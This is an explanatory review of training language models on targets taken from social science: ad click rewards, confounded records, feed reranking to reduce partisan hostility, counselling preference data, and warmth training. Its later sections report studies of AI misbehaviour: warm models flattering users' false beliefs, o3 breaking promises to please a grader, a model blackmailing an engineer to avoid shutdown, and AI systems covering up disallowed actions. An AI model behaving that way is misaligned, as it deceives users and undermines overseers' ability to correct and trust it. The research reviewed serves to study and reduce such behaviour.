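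They then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for long text. After a certain point, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though the score kept rising. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the language model.

A ten-week experiment in 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

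Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from giving it more variations to choose from. This hardly matters to an advertiser, because the experiment measured the tool as people used it. None of the other systems trained on theory or clicks, in the earlier customer service and headline examples, was tested in actual use.

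The training pairs are less reliable. Meta's delivery system optimises which version of an ad it shows, so two versions may have reached different people. The live experiment shows that the labels were good enough for training to raise clicks, but it does not show that every difference between the texts caused a difference in clicks.

### Outcome records without random assignment

Most companies have records of what they published and how it performed, but few experiments. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how training on such records can go wrong. Suppose Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on bookings may learn to use the word for a luxury property too. Price is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the text and the outcome. The studies behind the hotel rule had the same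 problem.

Loghmani demonstrated this with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays got higher scores, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the data. A model that only imitated the answers used "Happy" in 13.7% of its replies, close to the expected one in seven. A model trained with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%, even though the greeting had no effect on the scores.

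Records without experiments can still be useful. Loghmani kept only one headline from each Upworthy test, as if the site had never run any, and trained a model to predict click rates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.74 at picking the better headline in new tests. A model trained on the actual comparisons scored 0.82. The first model had only about a quarter as many headlines, which may explain some of the gap.

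Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributed to each outcome and subtracts it before training. In one simulation, engagement with a sports headline was the headline's positivity plus 0.1 times the popularity of the topic:

engagement = positivity + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Popularity fell by 10.5 points for each point of positivity, as might happen if bad news attracted more readers. This drop lowered engagement by 1.05, so a point of positivity appeared to change engagement by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, although its true effect was +1. A model trained on raw engagement wrote headlines with an average positivity of 0.49, only slightly above the untrained model's 0.45. With the correction, the average was 0.85.

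The correction works only for confounders that the developer has thought of and measured. It also needs a credible way to separate their effect from the effect of the text, which is easier with simulated data than with a company's records.

### Whether a click measures value

There is a good case for training on clicks. They come from people who are browsing for their own reasons and aren't trying to confirm a theory or please a researcher. Clicking also takes a little time, so a click is better evidence of interest than a rating from someone paid to give one.

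However, people click before they have read the article. Both headlines in a test lead to the same page, so the winning headline attracts more readers without improving what they read. Suppose 10,000 people see each of two headlines. The plain one gets 100 clicks, and 80 of those readers are glad they opened the article. The teasing one gets 140 clicks, but only 70 readers are glad. Judged by clicks, the teasing headline is better, even though it satisfied fewer people and disappointed 70 instead of 20.

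The Upworthy archive can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't record what individual readers did after clicking. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes research on how an article's language holds readers' attention, based on over 600,000 reading sessions. Measuring attention would at least expose headlines that readers regret clicking within seconds, though attention isn't the same as value either.

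Meta's researchers also treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which advertisers ultimately want but which are too rare to give a clear signal for each piece of text. This trade-off is common because the outcomes people care about most are often delayed or infrequent.

Upworthy's experience suggests that clicks can be a poor guide for a publisher too. In 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Its editors had sometimes published a headline that did not get the best click rate. The archive records which version they chose, so a developer could leave out the pairs in which they chose the headline with the lower rate.

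## Social media feeds ranked by a measure of partisan hostility

Social media companies choose which posts to show largely by predicting clicks, likes and comments, so their feeds have the same weakness as headlines chosen by click rate. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The ranked feed contained more partisan hostility and left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

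*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking posts by a measure of partisan hostility from political science. An objective function is a formula for what a system should maximise or minimise, and a "societal" one takes that formula from social science. A language model scores the posts, and the scores reorder the feed. Nobody retrains the model, so this target affects how posts are ranked but not how a chatbot answers. Unlike Wang and Ge with their hotel rule, Jia, Lam and colleagues also tested whether the people they hoped to influence changed in the intended direction.

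### From survey questions to scores for posts

Jia and colleagues took eight variables from Voelkel et al. (2024), who tested 25 ways of reducing hostility and antidemocratic attitudes among 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans:

- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters;
- support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting a lost election;
- support for violence against the other party;
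- support for undemocratic candidates;
- opposition to cooperation between the parties;
- distrust of people in general;
- social distance, or reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters;
- biased evaluation of politicised facts.

Voelkel et al. measured these variables by surveying people about their own attitudes. Jia and colleagues needed to score posts, so they rated how much each post would promote each attitude in its readers. This adds the causal claim that posts expressing an attitude spread it.

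Two of the researchers wrote a coding manual and rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each of eight variables, giving every post a total between 8 and 24. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then turned the manual into prompts for GPT-4. On 200 posts not used to refine the prompts, GPT-4's totals agreed with the human totals at an alpha of 0.78.

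Agreement was much worse on some individual variables. For partisan animosity, alpha was 0.81, but for support for undemocratic practices it was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The human raters had given about 99% of the posts the lowest rating on this variable, so a program that always answered "1" would have been right about 99% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. Jia and colleagues blame the rarity of such posts, and point out that a variable on which almost every post scores 1 has little influence on the human ranking.

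The scoring rule may also be at fault. A post scores 3 for support for undemocratic practices if it supports one and contains both partisan name-calling and emotional or exaggerated language. It scores 2 if it supports no such practice but contains either kind of language. For example, the post "The crooks in the other party have shut half our polling stations!" protests against an undemocratic practice, but it scores 2 for supporting one because it contains the word "crooks". A polite proposal to shut the polling stations fits none of the three ratings, because it supports an undemocratic practice without using either kind of language.

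### Tests on an artificial feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six versions of a mock feed or to no feed. Each version showed 60 political posts. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which the researchers reversed to measure animosity. The table compares each group with the people whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. In this study, the human raters scored the posts.

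| Feed | Difference in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved down | −5.0 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts behind a warning | −3.2 |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving posts down had an effect of *d* = 0.25 with a p-value of 0.02, which is modest evidence in a study that compared 21 pairs of groups. But Jia and colleagues repeated the test three months later on 558 new people and again found a reduction of 5 to 6 points, whether the scores came from the human raters or GPT-4. They used the same posts and mock site, so the repeat provides little evidence about other content.

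The chronological feed did as well as the one based on eight variables and a language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that ranking by engagement may be the main danger. They recommend their own feed to platforms that want to keep control over the order of posts. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, however, a chronological feed did not reduce polarization.

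None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, which the researchers measured separately. Average support was already about 16 out of 100, so it had little room to fall, and participants spent only about seven minutes on the feed.

### The field experiment on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the method on real feeds on X (formerly Twitter). The preregistered experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign with 1,256 American participants, all Democrats or Republicans who had agreed to let the researchers alter their feeds. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives most of the details.

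Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared on the screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to whether each one expressed each of the eight variables. If a post received at least four yeses, the extension moved it down the feed without deleting it, and moved higher-scoring posts further. In a parallel experiment with separate participants, the extension inserted extra high-scoring posts near the top. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept X's own order. The first three days were a baseline, and the changes ran for the remaining seven.

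In practice the score measured partisan hostility more than opposition to democracy, because partisan animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear together. Those four variables were enough to meet the threshold and move a post down, even if it contained nothing about violence, elections or the courts. According to GPT-3.5's instructions, posts showing biased evaluation "may" discuss a controversial issue from a political stance, which describes much ordinary argument. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the change met the threshold.

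People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party at the end of the experiment than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more felt 2.48 points colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing together because the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group was also 3.24 points warmer and the second 2.56 points colder.

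Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) repeats the comparison. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is for any one person. If feelings varied as much as in Jia and colleagues' first study (a standard deviation of 22 points), a shift of 2.11 points is a *d* of about 0.09. A random person with the altered feed would then feel warmer than a random person in the control group about 53% of the time. The effect is less than half as large as on the mock feed, which is unsurprising because every post there was political, while only about 11% of the posts in participants' real feeds met the threshold.

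Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. But only about a third of participants were Republicans, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

The altered feeds also changed how people felt while scrolling. On scales from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, and those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement did not change, and the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on any of the four emotions.

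The effect on engagement is less clear. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the earlier version of the paper, they averaged 42 minutes a day and the control group averaged 47, but the differences in time, likes and reposts were all small enough to be due to chance. A platform would want a larger trial before dismissing a possible 10% drop in the time people spend on it.

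The experiment also lacked a placebo. Moving hostile posts down probably left fewer political posts of any kind near the top of the feed, and inserting them added more. A control group whose extension moved the same number of randomly chosen political posts would show whether the eight variables mattered or people just feel warmer when they see less politics.

### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

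A platform that adopted this target to protect democracy would also be assuming that disliking opponents less makes people more committed to democratic rules. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, defended a version of this claim for norms such as the separation of powers. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, considered such claims almost entirely speculative and tested them.

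In five experiments with 12,341 people, Broockman and colleagues used several methods to change how participants felt about the other party, and produced a shift equivalent to three decades of change, about ten times what Piccardi and colleagues report. They tested many political outcomes, including how people responded to information about their own representatives in Congress, and found no evidence that the shift affected them. The shift changed only answers to general questions about relations between people.

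Jia and colleagues report that almost all of the 25 treatments tested by Voelkel et al., the source of the eight variables, reduced partisan animosity, but only several reduced support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence. This also suggests that animosity is not the main source of that support, because if it were, treatments that reduced animosity should usually have reduced the support too.

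The X experiment provides a direct test, because Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about the other seven variables before and after it. Seeing fewer hostile posts appeared to reduce biased evaluation of facts, and seeing more appeared to increase opposition to cooperation between the parties. Neither these nor any other results remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

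The feeds may still have affected democratic attitudes despite these findings. A week is short, and a sample of this size could miss small changes. Hostile posts might also do harm without making anyone dislike the other party more. For instance, a call for violence could influence a few readers who were already angry, and a survey of 1,256 people would probably miss them.

The effect of reducing polarization may also depend on the country. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in several countries. Reducing polarization increased support for democratic principles and willingness to compromise, except in the United States, where it had no effect. In *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) call the question "hotly debated".

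A platform could still adopt the target because it considers partisan hostility bad in itself, or because its users would rather be less angry. The X experiment supports both aims, at least in the short term. If the aim is to protect democracy, the platform should compare rankings by their measured effect on support for violence or for rejecting election results, because a ranking could make users warmer toward the other party without reducing support for either.

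Ranking feeds by this score could even do some damage. Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. But a ranking that treats hostile language as a sign of opposition to democracy will sometimes hide people who are defending it. The voter who complained about the polling stations was angry and partisan, and the ranking could well have moved the complaint down.

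### Duration, other platforms and repetition

Piccardi and colleagues measured the final outcomes the day after the experiment ended. Beckwith notes that nobody knows whether the effects last (*Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*), and Piccardi (2025) lists long-term effects among the questions still to study (*Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*). The participants used X in a desktop browser, while most people read social media on their phones. Tucker and Allen (2025) warn in a commentary on the experiment that later changes to a platform can invalidate earlier findings about it (*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*).

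Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same scoring method and new participants. The nearest follow-up, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of five new rankings, none of which used the eight variables. The ranking closest to Piccardi and colleagues' method moved insults and moral outrage down and compassionate or well-reasoned posts up.

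Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' X experiment and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. But the 2.1 points measure only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler towards their own. On the full index of polarization, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that the rankings had influenced who dropped out.

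The follow-up by Stray and colleagues suggests that a small effect can continue for months while a new ranking stays in place, and that it isn't limited to one way of scoring posts. It also adds to doubts about whether these rankings change democratic attitudes, as support for partisan violence didn't change significantly, although trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X.

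Stray and colleagues also had to drop one of their measures. They had planned to move up posts that a classifier rated as nuanced, but found that the classifier was mostly detecting long comments.

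## Empathy and warmth: what else changes in the trained model

Unlike reordering a feed, training a chatbot to be more empathetic adjusts the same network that answers questions about medicine or history, so other behaviour can change along with the tone.

### A counselling dataset built on seven principles

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces PsyCoPref, a set of preference pairs for replies to people seeking counselling. The team, which included experts in social work and psychiatry, based it on its own principles. By these principles, a good reply shows empathy, fits the client's situation, is clear, avoids harm, encourages the client to explore their own thoughts, supports their autonomy, and suits their "stage of change". Under the last principle, someone unsure about giving up drinking needs a different reply from someone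 who has already stopped.

Zhang and colleagues collected 26,483 messages from clients. For each message, four models drawn from a pool of twenty wrote a reply, and GPT-4o graded every reply from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles. The researchers averaged each reply's grades and paired replies whose averages differed by at least one point, which produced 34,329 training pairs.

Averaging can hide a serious fault. If one reply gets 5 on six principles and 1 on avoiding harm, and another gets 3 on those six and 5 on avoiding harm, their averages are 4.43 and 3.29, so the harmful reply becomes the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case.

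Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87%, and one agreed with the labels on 92%, the other on 85%. This suggests the labels reflect what therapists consider a good reply, although the therapists also worked from the seven principles and the filter had already removed the close calls.

The researchers then used DPO to train a Llama model with eight billion parameters. In the most successful version, the model wrote eight new replies to each message, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the model further on those. GPT-4o, judging by the same principles, preferred the trained model's replies to its own 87% of the time, up from 29% before training. When the replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's, it preferred them 77% of the time. A smaller model's rate fell from 69% to 46% under the same limit, so its lead over GPT-4o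 depended on writing longer replies. The therapists also preferred the larger model's replies overall.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure any outcome for clients, such as whether they felt better or came back. In one published reply, the model teaches an anxious client a "3-4-5" exercise, which involves taking three seconds to notice a thought, four to consider what matters, and five to imagine acting on it. The researchers count this as a strength but give no evidence that the exercise helps. They say a therapist should review the model's replies before any client sees them.

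### Specific techniques or common factors

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about what makes therapy work. Some credit specific techniques, such as exposure, in which a client with a phobia gradually faces what they fear. Others credit "common factors" that most therapies share, including an empathetic therapist, a good working relationship and the client's expectation of getting better.

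Supporters of common factors point out that established therapies often do about equally well when trials compare them directly. Supporters of techniques reply that an average over many conditions can hide large differences between therapies for a particular condition. Clients who find their therapist empathetic also tend to improve more, but this may be partly because improving leads clients to think better of their therapist.

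The seven principles lean towards common factors, since none of them assesses whether a reply uses a suitable technique. Suppose a man who fears lifts writes that he now walks up to his office on the twelfth floor. A reply that praises his determination and respects his choice could score well on empathy and autonomy, but a therapist using exposure would want him to practise taking the lift. If techniques matter most, the label could favour the worse reply.

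If common factors matter most, PsyCoPref targets more of the right qualities. But a working relationship develops over many sessions, and the dataset contains only single replies, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The research on human therapists also doesn't show that clients benefit in the same way from empathetic sentences written by a machine.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, examined a possible downside of such training. They took their definition of warmth from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge others partly by whether they seem to mean well. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that models had learned this association from human writing, so training for warmth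 would also make them less willing to correct a user.

They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound like a close friend's, and told it to keep every fact. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites. This differs from training on preference pairs, but the target comes from the same kind of theory.

The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase across tests and models was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than the average for any of the four tests.

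An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes some of the replies. When a user asked one warm model whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, it first wrote how glad it was that the user had asked, then wrote that many such foods can contain it.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, but only 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

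Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

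In the most important control, called "cold" training, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so retraining on these conversations did not by itself make these models much worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

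### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the first study lacked. They trained models on ChatGPT conversations with the original replies unchanged, and compared them with models trained on warm rewrites and on rewrites whose tone suited the topic. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over their three models.

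| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as the warm models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

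Differences in model size and training data may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Shi and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters, while all the models in the cold control were much larger. The only model in the first study that lost general knowledge also had eight billion parameters. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones may get worse mainly when the new replies are warm. The follow-up also used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave its models more opportunity to drift.

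The follow-up provides little evidence about whether training makes models more likely to agree with false beliefs. On its test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any training, so there was little room for an increase.

Some of the follow-up's own results also suggest that warmth can hurt performance. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without retraining it, reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's score in mathematics, so the effect depends on the model and the task. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, using the same prompts for a uniformly warm version and a version with a tone suited to each topic. Uniform warmth lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure in all three models, by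 an average of 15 points, while the suited tone raised the average by 2 points.

Some of the original rise in factual errors may therefore come from retraining, especially in the smallest model. But the follow-up still largely supports the finding that warm models more readily accept a user's false beliefs. Developers who want empathy should also consider which situations call for it, since a grieving user and a user with an algebra problem need different replies.

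### Four things a model might learn

Suppose the parcel company has trained its model to prefer explanations to apologies. A customer asks why her parcel is late, and the company doesn't know. The model's reply could depend on which of four lessons it learned from the labels.

| What the model learned | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| A surface cue: good replies contain explanations | Invent a reason, such as a closed depot |
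| Belief in the theory: explanations satisfy customers like this one | Look for something to explain, and recommend explanations to a manager who asks |
| Pleasing the grader: write whatever gets a high score | Invent a reason if it expects the grader to reward one and not to check it |
| The purpose: treat the customer fairly | Admit that it doesn't know, and say how to claim a refund |

When the depot really has closed, all four lessons can produce the same reply, so it may be impossible to tell from the training pairs which one the model learned. The counselling and warmth studies took their targets directly from social science. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments with different targets, so applying it to labels derived from theory is extrapolation.

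### Surface cues and what comes with them

Models learn cues readily. Training on clicks, for example, filled headlines with the word "shocking". The hotel model, however, usually broke its more complicated rule for procedural complaints. The warm models seem to have learned more than a cue, because their training replies were supposed to keep every fact, and a model that had learned only the friendly phrases should have stayed as accurate as before.

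Warmth can be separated from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) uses pairs of replies that share a warm opening and the same reasoning but reach different conclusions. In one pair, a parent won't let grandparents who refused flu shots hold a newborn, but gives priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. One reply advises the parent to apply the same rule to everyone, and the other agrees with the parent. These pairs are for evaluation, but a developer could train on similar ones by always preferring the better-supported conclusion, so that warmth wouldn't indicate which reply is right.

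Training on a narrow flaw can also have broad effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how training on 32 datasets affected 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, across 17 models. Some datasets contained 1,000 examples of a single fault in a single subject, and others were harmless. In about 22% of the test-set combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour, training clearly increased the misbehaviour. Datasets that pushed most consistently towards one fault tended to increase more of the others as well.

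Reading the data beforehand did little to predict the side effects. When leading models saw 100 examples and predicted which misbehaviours would increase, the best scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A method that combined a closer reading with records of earlier training runs reached 0.80. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the harmful datasets were designed to be harmful. Pairs based on a mistaken theory of complaints are less worrying, but their side effects may be just as hard to predict.

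### Belief in the theory

A model can learn a false claim if it trains on enough documents that treat it as true. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to give models invented beliefs, including that European law requires a certain style of programming. They wrote about 4,600 articles, memos and other documents for each imaginary world. They cite Slocum et al., who found that models use claims implanted this way much as they use real knowledge, applying them in related tasks and defending them when questioned.

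A model can know a claim without acting on it. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models could state the new belief when asked but often failed to use it in their work, so the researchers changed the training to make the belief more prominent.

PsyCoPref and the hotel pairs contain replies, not statements of the theory behind them, so a model could learn to write such replies without learning any claims about what helps clients or hotel guests. The danger that it adopts the theory is greater if a developer also trains it on documents that explain the theory. For example, a tutoring model trained on articles that praise learning styles might recommend them to a teacher who asks how to plan a lesson.

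### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a programming task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

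They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

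Saying that a model has some idea of its grader, or would change its replies if it believed the grader had changed, is a stronger claim than saying that it does well by the grader's standards. The PsyCoPref reward models learned GPT-4o's preferences very closely. They matched its labels on about 98% of test pairs, a higher rate than either therapist managed on a different and probably harder sample. That doesn't mean the stronger claim is true of the counselling model.

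Ordinary DPO doesn't score the model's outputs during training, so reward-seeking may be less likely with a fixed set of pairs derived from the theory. It becomes more plausible if a developer turns the theory into a reward for reinforcement learning. A model that had learned that its grader counts expressions of empathy could then produce them whether or not they helped the client.

### The purpose behind the rule

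The best evidence that training can teach a model more than the right action comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The first training set, about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training replies also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

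Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These conversations were much less like the test than the earlier training cases, but they lowered the rate just as far with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on test-like cases hardly helped. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

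The model may have learned the purpose behind the principles, or it may have learned to consider the ethics before acting, which leads to better choices on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better knowledge of Anthropic's principles also tended to behave better, a sign of progress. But these models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own, which suggests their learning was incomplete.

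More recently, however, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine what happens inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Chen and colleagues got poor forecasts from reading training data, which suggests that the effects of training are hard to predict.

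Teaching reasons might help with a social science target too, but nobody in these studies tried it. It would also make a mistaken theory more harmful. Suppose a counselling model learns to reflect a client's feelings "because this helps people recover". If the claim is false, the model may rely on it in conversations unlike any in its training. A reason such as "because people in distress deserve to be heard" would still hold if the finding about recovery did not replicate.

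## Ways to check that a target holds

A developer who wants to train a model on a social science finding can check it in five steps. They audit the finding, ask people about the labels, train a control model on placebo labels, measure the outcome in people, and test the model in the settings where people will use it. The early checks cost the least, and if the target fails one of them, the developer can skip the rest.

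### Auditing the finding

The audit takes a few days of reading. The developer looks for independent replications, an average effect corrected for publication bias, and preregistration, meaning the researchers filed their plan before they collected the data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the one that worked, but it doesn't fix a study that measured the wrong outcome.

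If there are enough studies for a meta-analysis, the prediction interval matters more than the average, because the developer's product is one more setting. The interval is roughly

mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings and SE is the standard error of the average. Suppose that explanations beat apologies by an average of d = 0.2 in studies of parcel complaints, with an SE of 0.05 and a τ of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.10 to 0.30, which looks safe. The prediction interval runs from −0.40 to 0.80. More studies would shrink SE but not τ, so the developer can't escape this uncertainty by waiting for a bigger literature.

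An audit can rule out a bad target, but a target that passes may still be bad, because the audit tests the finding and not the labels that a program derives from it.

### Asking people about the labels

For the second check, the developer draws a random sample of pairs, hides the labels, and asks people which answer they prefer. The best people to ask are those who will receive such answers, here customers with a late parcel. The two answers in each pair should have the same length and contain the same facts, or people's preferences may reflect differences in length or content instead of style.

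Weaker preferences take many more people to detect. With the usual 5% significance test, a developer needs about 620 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 56% preference, but only about 95 for a 64% preference. These are the win rates calculated earlier for correlations of 0.10, typical of SCORE's replications, and 0.25, typical of the original studies. A developer who trusted the published figure and asked 95 people would have about a 20% chance of detecting a 56% preference.

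The comparisons also have to be independent. If three people judge the same 200 pairs, the developer has 600 judgements, but people who see the same pair tend to agree. If their judgements correlate at 0.3, the 600 give about as much information as 375 independent ones. A rule that favours explanations for one type of complaint and apologies for another needs 620 comparisons for each type.

At the prices Lambert gives for human labels, 620 comparisons cost roughly $600 to $6,000, so a developer can use them to check 50,000 theory-derived labels and still keep most of the savings. The human labels also provide the win rate that soft labels require.

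People can prefer an answer that doesn't help them. Students might well choose the tutor that gives away the solution, and collecting more preference comparisons wouldn't show that they learned less.

### Training a control on placebo labels

The third check is to train another model on labels in which the developer has removed, shuffled or reversed the theory. Everything else should stay the same, including the training method, the prompts, the number of pairs, who wrote the answers and how long the answers are.

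Suppose that, under the parcel company's theory, explanations are better for complaints about procedure and apologies are better for complaints about rude staff, and that 80% of its pairs are labelled in favour of explanations. If the developer labels each pair by tossing a coin, the control model has no consistent style to learn and will stay close to where it started. A better placebo keeps 80% of the labels in favour of explanations but assigns them to complaints at random. Both models then learn to explain more, but only the one trained on the theory's labels learns to match the reply to the complaint. Any difference between them comes from this matching, which is the part the theory is meant to get right.

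A reversed placebo, which favours apologies for complaints about procedure, makes the contrast larger. If the model trained on the placebo does better, the result can also show that the theory is backwards.

### Random rewards that improved mathematics

A model can improve for reasons unrelated to the content of its labels or rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. With the usual reward, where a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score rose by 29.1 percentage points. It still rose by 21.4 points when the researchers gave rewards at random, and by 24.1 when they rewarded only wrong answers.

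The gains depended on the model. Random and incorrect rewards had little effect on most Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse.

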